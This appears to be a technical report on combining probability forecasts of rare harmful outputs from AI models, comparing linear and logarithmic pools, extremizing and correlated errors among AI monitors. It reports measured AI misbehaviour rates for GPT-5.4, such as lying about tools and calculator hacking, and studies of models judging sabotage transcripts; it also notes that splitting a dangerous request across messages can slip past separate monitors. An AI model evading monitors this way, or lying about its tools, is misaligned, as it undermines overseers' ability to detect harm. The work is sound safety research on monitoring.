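Before a release, a developer may have three estimates of how often a behaviour will occur, from the old model's rate, a forecast based on replayed conversations and an expert panel. The usual ways to combine them are averages of some kind. The choice of average usually changes the result by only a few percentage points when every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, but it can change the result by a factor of ten or more when harm is rare.

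### The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities. If forecaster i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The *logarithmic pool* averages the log odds instead, and then turns the result back into a probability:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

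If there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic pool gives outcome j the probability

p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *median* is the middle forecast once they are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle ones.

In the running example, A, B and C put the chance of a harmful output at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the linear pool is 3.7 in 10,000, while the logarithmic pool and the median are both about 1 in 10,000. For a system with ten million outputs a day, the linear pool implies 3,700 harmful outputs a day and the other two imply about 1,000. The linear pool is higher because C's forecast makes up 90% of the sum. The logarithmic pool matches B's forecast because the three log odds are evenly spaced. Whenever every forecast is below 50%, the logarithmic pool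 is never higher than the linear pool.

Most applications still use the linear pool, according to a 2019 paper cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). The 2026 paper also lists several newer rules. One of these, quantile averaging, is for forecasters who give a range instead of a single number. Suppose one forecaster thinks a rate is between 1 and 2 per 100,000 and another thinks it is between 10 and 20. The linear pool gives each range a 50% chance. Quantile averaging takes the average of matching *quantiles* (the lowest value with the lowest, the highest with the highest, and so on), which gives a single range from 5.5 to 11. This forecast is sharper, but most of its range is outside what either forecaster thought possible.

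### Matching the pool to the scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that each proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has its own matching pool. To find it, take the penalty for forecasting q if the output turns out harmless, and subtract the penalty if it turns out harmful. The difference measures how much the forecaster has riding on the outcome. For the two rules used so far, it is

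Brier score: q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1

log loss: −ln(1 − q) + ln q = ln(q/(1 − q))

A scoring rule gives a forecast of a yes-or-no event one score if the event happens and one if it doesn't. The *quasi-arithmetic pool* is the forecast for which the difference between these two scores equals the weighted average of the forecasters' differences. Under the Brier score, this means taking the weighted average of the probabilities, which gives the linear pool. Under log loss, it means doing the same with the log odds, which gives the logarithmic pool.

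The argument for this pool is a guarantee. Suppose a developer doesn't know whom to trust and picks one forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The matching pool has a lower penalty than this strategy has on average, whether or not the harm occurs, and no other forecast has a larger guaranteed improvement. (If all the forecasters agree, there is nothing to improve.)

The proof uses only the definition of the pool and the fact that the scoring rule is proper. By definition, the difference between the forecasters' average penalty and the pool's penalty is the same whichever outcome occurs. If the pooled forecast were the true probability, any other forecast would have a higher expected penalty, so the pool would do better than the forecasters' average in expectation. Because the difference is the same for both outcomes, the pool must do better in both. No other forecast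 can guarantee a larger improvement, because it would need a lower penalty than the pool for both outcomes. Its expected penalty would then be lower even if the pooled forecast were true, which is impossible under a proper scoring rule.

The two pools can differ widely. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. The table shows the log loss for each.

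| Forecast | Log loss if the event happens | Log loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two forecasters at random (average) | 3.80 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool, 3% | 3.48 | 0.03 |
| Linear pool, 25% | 1.38 | 0.29 |

The logarithmic pool improves on the random choice by 0.32 whether or not the event happens. The linear pool improves on it by 2.42 if the event happens but by only 0.06 if it doesn't. The guarantee gives these two cases equal importance, which a safety team may not want to do. It also doesn't show which pool is closer to the truth. Here the linear pool has the lower expected log loss if the true probability is above about 11%.

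Neyman and Roughgarden think 3% is the more sensible answer if both forecasters are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster needs strong evidence to go as low as 0.1%, while a forecast of 50% contains no evidence either way. They make the same point with three outcomes. One forecaster has nearly ruled out the first outcome, another has nearly ruled out the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, compared with 50% from the linear pool.

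However, 50% means "no evidence" only if the event happens about half the time. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a monitor's estimate of 0.1% for an output adds nothing to the base rate, while an estimate of 50% is a strong warning. The logarithmic pool of the two is about 3%, which discards most of that warning. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* has a similar example about 20 coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence 10%. Only the second expert claims to know anything about the outcome, although the first gave the more extreme probability. The linear pool for that sequence is 5%, and the logarithmic pool is about 1 in 3,000.

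### Zeros, outliers and rival models

Each rule has a weakness that appears when one forecaster is badly wrong. The table shows the running example with one forecast changed at a time.

| Change | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A says 1 in a billion | 3.7 in 10,000 | 1 in 215,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A says zero | 3.7 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
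| C says 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the logarithmic pool, a single forecast of zero makes the pooled probability zero, however small its weight and whatever the other forecasts are. Setting a minimum probability prevents this, but the result then depends largely on the minimum chosen. If A's zero is replaced with 1 in a million, the pooled probability is about 1 in 22,000. If it is replaced with 1 in a billion, the pooled probability is ten times lower.

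A forecast that is merely close to zero can also make a logarithmic pool much less accurate. In a worst case adapted from Neyman and Roughgarden, one forecaster gives an event a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, another gives it 50%, and it happens. The equally weighted logarithmic pool has a log loss of about 50, compared with 0.69 for the second forecaster. Neyman and Roughgarden avoid this problem by assuming that forecasters are calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster would almost never give such a low probability to an event that happens. AI monitors aren't always calibrated, as Llama-Guard 4's poor log loss suggests.

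The linear pool has the opposite weakness. A forecast that is far too low barely changes it, but one that is far too high can dominate it. This may be the better weakness for a safety team, because it leads to false alarms. But if one bad monitor keeps the pooled probability high all the time, the team can't use it to decide which outputs to block.

The median ignores a single outlier in either direction, which is a problem if the outlier is right. Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* gave one example where the outlier is wrong and one where it is right. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine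 of them estimate a tiny probability from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right. With AI monitors, the lone high forecast may come from the only monitor trained on that kind of harm, and the developer would need to know that before choosing the median.

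For rival models of the world, the right answer is clear. Suppose that the rate of harmful outputs will be 1 in 100 if attackers have found a way around the system's safeguards and 1 in a million if they haven't, and that both cases are equally likely. The probability that the next output is harmful is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200. This is the linear pool, with each model's weight equal to the probability that it is correct. The logarithmic pool gives 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times too low. The linear pool is the right expected rate, but the actual rate will be about twice as high or nearly zero, so the developer should also keep the two separate forecasts.

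### The dispute over odds and probabilities

Researchers and forecasters disagree about which average should be the default. The main theoretical argument for averaging log odds is that the logarithmic pool is *externally Bayesian*, which means that if all forecasters receive the same new evidence and agree on how strong it is, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. This holds because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, and therefore to the average.

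The linear pool with fixed weights does not have this property. If new evidence multiplies the odds by ten, the earlier forecasts of 0.1% and 50% become 1% and 91%, and their linear pool is 46%. If the forecasts are pooled first, the same evidence raises the pooled probability from 25% to 77%. Defenders of the linear pool can reply that the weights should have changed too, because the second forecaster thought the event more likely and so had more reason to expect this evidence. If the weights are adjusted in proportion to the probability each forecaster gave to the evidence, the linear pool is 77% in either order.

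The main theoretical argument for averaging probabilities is that the pooled probabilities of separate events should add up to the pooled probability that any of them occurs. Suppose two forecasters agree that 10 in 100,000 outputs will be harmful. One expects 9 cases of hate and 1 of violence, and the other expects the reverse. The linear pool gives 5 of each, 10 in total. The logarithmic pool gives 3 of each, a total of 6, although both forecasters said 10. Treating hate, violence and "harmless" as three outcomes and rescaling them to add up to 1 still gives 6. A developer using the logarithmic pool would therefore get a lower total by pooling each category separately than by pooling the totals.

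*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5%. One reader suggested rescaling the three numbers to a third each. The author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that the linear pool can lose its advantage when forecasters answer different questions. In their example, two judges give an event probabilities of 20% and 0%, which average 10%. Two judges also give probabilities of 40% and 0% that this event and another will both happen, which average 20%. Each judge is consistent, but the averages are not, because two events can't be more likely to happen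 together than one of them is to happen at all. The same could happen with monitors that cover different kinds of harm. To fix this, Predd and colleagues find the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the forecasts.

Another argument for the linear pool is that decisions depend on the expected number of harmful outputs, which is proportional to their probability. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.01%, the harm that results from acting on the forecast depends mostly on whether the first is right. Averaging log odds gives equal importance to whether the second should have said 0.001%, which may not affect the decision at all.

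*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging log odds is never right. A reader responded with a simulation in which calibrated experts check the same developing situation at different, unknown times. Those who look later know more and usually give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. The author first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after an explanation. The essay's claim therefore seems too strong, although in this case the last expert's forecast alone would have been best.

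Neyman and Roughgarden cite two studies of real forecasts in which the logarithmic pool did very well, and the reader who ran the simulation says that averaged log odds and medians consistently beat averaged probabilities on Metaculus, a forecasting website. But people on such sites mostly forecast news events, few of which are as rare as 1 in 10,000. The logarithmic pool is usually closer to 0 or 1 than the linear pool, so it may have done better only because the linear pool was not extreme enough.

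The theoretical arguments for averaging log odds and for the linear pool mostly apply to different situations. If the forecasters are calibrated and have different evidence about the same output, a very low probability is informative, and averaging log odds preserves that information. If the forecasters are alternative models of the world, or if the question is how many harmful outputs to expect in total, the linear pool is safer.

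### Why averages are underconfident

Even if every forecaster is calibrated, their average generally isn't. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful. The first monitor flags one output in fifty, giving it a 50% probability of harm, and half of the flagged outputs are harmful. It gives 0% to the rest, none of which are harmful. The second monitor gives every output 1%. Both monitors are calibrated, but their average, the linear pool, gives 25.5% to the flagged outputs and 0.5% to the rest, and both numbers are too close to the 1% base rate.

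Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that this happens whenever a weighted average combines calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ, extending an earlier result by Ranjan and Gneiting. It happens because averaging reduces variance. Let Y be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. For any calibrated forecast X, the covariance of X and Y equals the variance of X, so Y rises on average by one point for every point that X rises. The pool's covariance with Y is the average of the forecasters' variances, but the pool's variance is smaller because the forecasters' differences partly cancel. Y therefore rises on average by more than one point for each point that the pool rises, and by two in the example with two monitors.

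The linear pool of calibrated forecasters still gets the total number of harmful outputs right. Over 100,000 outputs, the linear pool of the two monitors correctly predicts 1,000 harmful ones. The logarithmic pool gives the flagged outputs 9% and the rest zero, which adds up to only about 183. The logarithmic pool is never higher than the linear pool when all forecasts are at or below 50%, so if calibrated forecasters stay in that range and sometimes disagree, their logarithmic pool will always predict too little harm overall. A developer can correct for this with labelled past outcomes, but without them the linear pool is the better estimate of the total.

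Satopää and Ungar expect the median to be underconfident too, since it also tends to reduce variance. In their example, several forecasters each give an event 90%, each from different evidence. The combined evidence should justify more than 90%, but any average of identical forecasts is still 90%.

### Extremizing

The usual remedy is *extremizing*, or moving the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The simplest version multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 90% becomes about 96%.

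The reason extremizing helps is easiest to see when forecasters share a starting point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains that an average counts that starting point once for every forecaster. Suppose two teams both know of an old test that found 1 harmful output in 10,000. Each team then checks a different 10,000 outputs and finds 3 harmful ones. Both teams forecast 4 in 20,000, or 2 in 10,000, so their average is also 2 in 10,000. But the three tests together found 7 in 30,000, or about 2.3 in 10,000, which is further from the original rate. If both teams had checked the same outputs, 2 in 10,000 would have been correct and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

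For rare events, the simple version can push the forecast the wrong way. Multiplying log odds moves a forecast away from 50%, so any forecast below 50% gets smaller. With d = 1.5, the logarithmic pool of A, B and C falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million without any new evidence that the system is safe.

Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as moving away from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and the pooled forecast is 30%, the extremized forecast should be higher than 30%. In log odds, with b for the log odds of the base rate, this becomes

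extremized log odds = b + d × (pooled log odds − b)

Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the monitors' pooled forecast for one output is 1 in 1,000. With d = 1.5, this formula raises the forecast to about 1 in 320, while multiplying the log odds by d lowers it to about 1 in 32,000. The results differ by a factor of 100, and only the first is a reason to be more suspicious of the output.

The *beta-transformed linear pool*, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It passes the linear pool through a curve with two adjustable parameters, α and β. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to other kinds of forecasts. If both parameters are 1, the forecast doesn't change. If they are equal and greater than 1, the curve moves forecasts away from 50%, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes. With both set to 2, the linear pool of A, B and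 C would fall from 3.7 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10 million. Unequal parameters can make the curve suit a rare event, but someone then has to estimate both from past outcomes.

Even with the right base rate, extremizing can be a mistake. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that information shared by all the forecasters lowers the best amount of extremizing and can make it better to move the forecast towards the base rate instead. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that the ideal extremizing factor can take any value, depending on the forecasts and how the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) warns that the usual methods can overfit (fit accidents of past data).

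Overfitting is a particular danger when harm is rare, because the best factor for adjusting the pool then depends on a few harmful outputs. Lichtendahl and colleagues found their method more accurate than existing ones at predicting loan defaults and defective used cars, but they had far more data. With only a handful of confirmed harms, leaving the pool unadjusted seems safer.

### Pooling the forecasts for GPT-5.4

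Williams and colleagues published the simulation's forecast, the old model's rate and the observed outcome for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, but did not pool the two forecasts. The figures below are this report's own calculation from their rounded rates, with equal weights. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the natural logarithms of the forecast and observed rates, so 0.69 corresponds to a factor of 2 and 0.87 to a factor of 2.4. The log loss is the excess over a perfect forecast per 100,000 replies, summed over the categories.

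| Forecast | Error in log rate | Error without calculator hacking | Excess log loss | Excess log loss without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.87 | 0.56 | 235 | 161 |
| Old model's rate | 0.76 | 0.73 | 171 | 154 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.74 | 0.58 | 155 | 112 |
| Linear pool | 0.69 | 0.59 | 123 | 92 |

On the full set, both pools have a smaller error in log rate than either source, and the linear pool has the smallest. But the error depends heavily on calculator hacking, the category where the simulation is least accurate. Without that category, the simulation alone has the smallest error and the two pools are almost equal.

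The error in log rate is also not a proper score. A forecaster who thought rates of 1 and 100 per 100,000 equally likely would minimise her expected error by reporting 10, although her expected rate is about 50. Log loss doesn't have this problem, and it favours the linear pool whether or not calculator hacking is included. Much of the linear pool's advantage comes from fabricated facts, where only the old rate was close, and lying about tools, where only the simulation was close.

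The linear pool also had an advantage that may not last. It gives higher forecasts than the logarithmic pool, and the simulation was too low in 12 of the 20 categories and the old rate in 13. The logarithmic pool was closer for mentions of being tested, where the forecasts were 2.7 and 10.3 per 100,000 and the outcome was 2.2. Extremizing away from 50% would have made most of the errors worse, since even a factor of 1.1 lowers a forecast of 10 per 100,000 to 4.

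GPT-5.4 is only one release, but the same paper has rates for nine categories of harmful content in two earlier releases, reconstructed after the fact. For GPT-5.1, the simulation's error in log rate was 0.43, compared with 1.23 for the old rate. For GPT-5.2, the old rate did better, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.83 for the simulation. The linear pool came second both times, with errors of 0.62 and 0.52, and the logarithmic pool came third, with 0.78 and 0.57. A developer who chose the simulation for GPT-5.2 because it had the lowest error for GPT-5.1 would have had the worst of the four forecasts.

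## Overlapping evidence and shared errors

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, and that two monitors each assign the same output a 1% probability of harm. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 1%. This is correct if both monitors relied on the same evidence, such as the same suspicious phrase. If their evidence was independent, the combined probability should be about 50%. A developer who blocks outputs above 10% should therefore allow this one in the first case and block it in the second.

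### How two forecasts of 1% can mean 50%

If 1,000 of ten million outputs are harmful, and each monitor flags 505 of the harmful outputs and 49,995 of the harmless ones, then 1% of the outputs it flags are harmful. A calibrated monitor will therefore give each output it flags a 1% probability of being harmful.

If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it flags the same 50,500 outputs, and 1% of them are still harmful. Suppose instead that the monitors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among harmful outputs, the second monitor is as likely to flag those the first one caught as those it missed, and likewise among harmless outputs. The second monitor flags 50.5% of harmful outputs, so it flags about 255 of the 505 that the first one caught. It flags 0.5% of harmless outputs, so it repeats only about 250 of the first monitor's 49,995 false alarms. Both monitors therefore flag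 a total of about 505 outputs, and about half of these are harmful.

Two monitors that are conditionally independent given whether harm is present still agree more often than they would by chance, because both respond to harm. Conditional independence requires only that nothing else makes their outputs correlated.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let the odds of harm be O₀ before anyone looks at the output. Forecaster i's evidence multiplies the odds by Rᵢ, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the output is harmful than if it is harmless. The forecaster therefore reports odds of Oᵢ = O₀Rᵢ. If the evidence is conditionally independent, the factors multiply, and the combined odds are O₀R₁R₂…R_K. Replacing each Rᵢ with Oᵢ/O₀ and taking logarithms gives

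combined log odds = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_K − (K − 1)b

where ℓᵢ is forecaster i's log odds and b is the log odds of the base rate. Each forecaster has already included the base rate, so adding K forecasts counts it K times, which is K − 1 times too many. For the two monitors, the sum is −4.595 − 4.595 + 9.210 = 0.020, or a probability of 50.5%. The rule is the same as extremizing the logarithmic pool away from the base rate by a factor of K.

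The combined forecast depends heavily on the base rate, which a plain average ignores. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were harmful, two independent forecasts of 1% would combine to about 9%. If only 1 in 100,000 were harmful, they would combine to 91%, because each 1% forecast would then reflect much stronger evidence of harm.

The rule also applies only to the probability of a single event, and it would be badly wrong for rates. If two large replays of different conversations both find that 1% of outputs are harmful, the rate is probably close to 1%, not 50%. In an example from Neyman, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and two experts forecast whether it will land heads tomorrow. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should say 2/3. If both experts saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips that both landed heads, it should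 be 3/4. Adding log odds would give 4/5, which is too high because the rule requires the flips to be independent given tomorrow's result, and they are independent only given the coin's bias.

### What the two numbers leave out

Both forecasts are 1% whether the evidence was shared or independent, so a pooling formula that uses only the forecasts gives the same answer either way. As in the lottery and virus examples, that answer cannot be right in both cases.

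Forecasts can even leave out everything the experts jointly know about the outcome. In another of Neyman's examples, two experts each see one random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert has to forecast 50%, although together they know the outcome. Something similar could happen if a user splits a dangerous request into two harmless-looking messages and each of two monitors reads only one of them.

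Real monitors probably fall somewhere between full overlap and none. Neyman works out the exact combination for a model in which the forecasters' evidence follows bell curves. If K forecasters have equally strong evidence, and each pair has a correlation of r given the truth, his formula simplifies to

combined log odds = b + K/(1 + (K − 1)r) × (average log odds − b)

The table applies this to the two monitors.

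| Correlation of the evidence, r | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a small overlap in evidence makes a large difference, so a developer who isn't sure the monitors are independent shouldn't use 50%. Neyman mentions research on real forecasts in which doubling the average did well regardless of the number of forecasters. With only two monitors, though, doubling assumes that their evidence doesn't overlap at all.

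The developer can learn something about the overlap without labels by counting the outputs that both monitors flag. Over the ten million outputs, independent monitors would both flag about 505, and identical ones would both flag 50,500. Suppose they actually both flag 5,000. Each monitor flags only 505 harmful outputs, so at most 505 of the 5,000 can be harmful, and an output flagged by both has at most about a 10% probability of being harmful. This bound holds for any kind of overlap, but only if the monitors are calibrated.

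### Errors that averaging can't remove

Two monitors can rely on the same evidence, such as a particular phrase, and both be perfectly calibrated. The only mistake would be to count that evidence twice when combining their forecasts. Monitors can also share errors. If two monitors were trained using the same grader, and that grader missed a certain kind of harm, both will give that harm probabilities that are too low, so their average will be too low as well.

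The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose K forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of K variances, each equal to σ², and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the correlation between any two forecasts' errors is ρ = 0.5, an average of ten forecasts still has 55% of the variance of a single forecast, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. Adding more forecasters cannot bring the variance below 50%. If each forecast of a rate is typically off by a factor of 3, the geometric mean of the ten will typically be off by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 1.4 for independent errors.

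The formula covers errors that vary from one question to the next. If every forecaster is always too low by a factor of two, averaging their forecasts won't reduce that error, but comparing the forecasts with past outcomes would reveal it and make it easy to correct.

### The two forecasts for GPT-5.4

The GPT-5.4 forecasts that Williams and colleagues published seem to share errors. The simulation and the old model's rate were both too low in 11 of the 20 categories and both too high in 5. They erred in opposite directions in 3, and in the remaining category, violent wrongdoing, the simulation matched the outcome to the published precision. Their errors in log rate have a correlation of about 0.63, or 0.65 without calculator hacking. At 0.63, averaging two equally good forecasts removes only about 18% of the error variance, compared with half if the errors were independent.

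Some of this correlation arises because both forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so an unusually high outcome makes both look too low. If the two forecasts and the outcome were three unrelated numbers with equal variance, the errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. The outcome also covers only two weeks in March 2026. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that.

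Another possible cause is that both forecasts used older conversations, which people had with GPT-5.2. If people started asking GPT-5.4 for different things, neither forecast would reflect the change. The shared grader is a less likely cause, because anything it fails to detect is left out of both the forecasts and the outcome.

The table can't show which explanation is right, because its 20 categories come from a single release and something that affected one category could easily have affected several others.

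### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Using several AI models as monitors helps only if they make different mistakes, and recent measurements are discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, nine such models are worth

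9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%), and on two other sets of questions the best model clearly beat the vote. The more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors, even with the correct answers available.

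People disagree on many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority views that the models share. But other tests also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair of related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time, but that baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models. Newer models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

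Choosing models from different developers seems like an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open-weight models by measuring how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same one at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

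The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap. In tests with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

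Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy matters more than its family when choosing a second model. Their formula supports this for models that are often wrong. If both accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving the error rates lowers them to 4.2%. Correlation matters much more for very accurate monitors, however. If each monitor misses 1% of harmful outputs, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share that both miss to 0.27%, from 0.01% for independent monitors.

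Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labels by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is below 72 and whether it is above 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it doesn't show that the models are right.

Shared mistakes are a particular concern in medicine, where a doctor may find a unanimous answer reassuring. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested four groups of three models on 200 radiology questions, with each group deciding by majority vote. On average, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions without reference material and 6.5% with retrieved articles. In the worst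 case, a group of large models with retrieved articles got 26 questions wrong, 18 of them unanimously. On average, the groups did slightly worse than their best member.

Better evidence helped more than voting. When Wind and colleagues gave the models a clinician's explanation with one distracting sentence added, three of the four groups were unanimously wrong on only 1.5% to 2% of the questions. The clinician knew the correct answer when writing the explanation, so a real hospital couldn't expect such a large improvement. The study also counted votes, whereas pooling the models' probabilities might have shown more doubt about some of the wrong answers.

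### When combining AI forecasters helps

A forecaster that is less accurate than the others can still improve a combination if it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search the news and forecast events. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The variance formula, extended to forecasters of unequal accuracy, gives a condition for such an improvement. If the weaker forecaster's typical error is 20% larger, a simple average beats the stronger forecaster whenever the correlation of their errors is below 0.65.

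Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their forecasting system were unstable and that averaging many runs helped a lot. But language models also tend to hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. More runs of the same model would repeat this error, so they extremize the final forecast, moving it further from 50%. They also tried having a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, which did worse than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. It worked better to have the model find where the forecasts disagreed and search for new evidence to settle the disagreements.

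Letting models discuss a case before their ratings are averaged can also help. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read transcripts of an AI agent's behaviour and rate how suspicious it was from 0 to 10, producing 18 separate ratings per transcript. The models then discussed each transcript in groups of three, trying to agree on a rating within ten rounds. The average of the 6 group ratings was more accurate than the average of the 18 individual ratings in 19 of the 25 transcripts that contained sabotage.

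The comparison leaves out 25 harmless transcripts whose individual ratings were already too low to improve much. Using only harmful cases favours any method that raises suspicion ratings. But the highest average rating for a harmless transcript rose only from 2.7 to 2.8, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from rating every transcript as more suspicious. In a separate test on World Cup results, where the models gave actual probabilities, averaging the group forecasts did better on 31 of 44 questions.

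Discussion between copies of one model did not improve results in the two tasks where Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried it, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging research papers. Discussion also removes any independence the models had. When each model rated the sabotage transcripts again in private after discussion, it repeated the group's rating in 417 of 447 cases. Pooling those ratings as separate forecasts would count each group's rating three times.

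### Combining whole forecasters

All the pools so far combine the forecasts for one output at a time. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, combine the forecasters themselves, using what each one reports in every kind of situation. In their example, adapted here to monitors, three kinds of output are equally common. The first monitor can't tell kind 1 from kind 2, and the second can't tell kind 2 from kind 3.

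| Kind of output | First monitor | Second monitor | Average | Combined forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

If both monitors are calibrated, the true rates can be worked out with simple arithmetic. The second monitor gives 10% only to kind 1, so 10% of kind 1 is harmful. The first monitor gives 30% to kinds 1 and 2 together, so kind 2 must be 50% harmful for the two to average 30%. Kind 3 is 70% harmful because the first monitor gives that forecast to no other kind. The combined forecaster is better than either monitor or their average, and building it requires no labelled outputs.

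The method requires exactly calibrated monitors and knowledge of how common each kind of output is and how each monitor responds to it. It can amplify small errors. If the first monitor's 30% should have been 33%, the rate for kind 2 would be 56%, so an error of 3 percentage points becomes one of 6. With rates as low as 1 in 10,000, similar errors could easily exceed the rate.

Tang and Zhang prove that a computer can efficiently find the best combination, or come as close to it as one likes, if the combined forecaster may randomise, giving different forecasts to the same kind of output. If it must give each kind of output a fixed forecast, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even with two forecasters, one of which always reports the base rate.

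The developer can count the outputs that both 1% monitors flag, but can't tell from this how many are harmful. Each monitor's calibration determines only the total number of harmful outputs among its flags, and that total could be split in many ways between outputs that both monitors flag and outputs that only one flags. Labelling a random sample of the outputs that both flag can settle the question quickly. Of 100 such outputs, about 50 should be harmful if the monitors' evidence is independent, and about 1 if it is the same.

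## Learning the weights from outcomes

Labels can also show which forecasters deserve more weight. Suppose a grader labels every output immediately and without error. A developer with no opinion about A, B and C can then start with equal weights and adjust them as labels arrive.

The usual measure of such a method is its *regret*, which V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, define as

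regret = total loss of the combined forecast − total loss of the best forecaster

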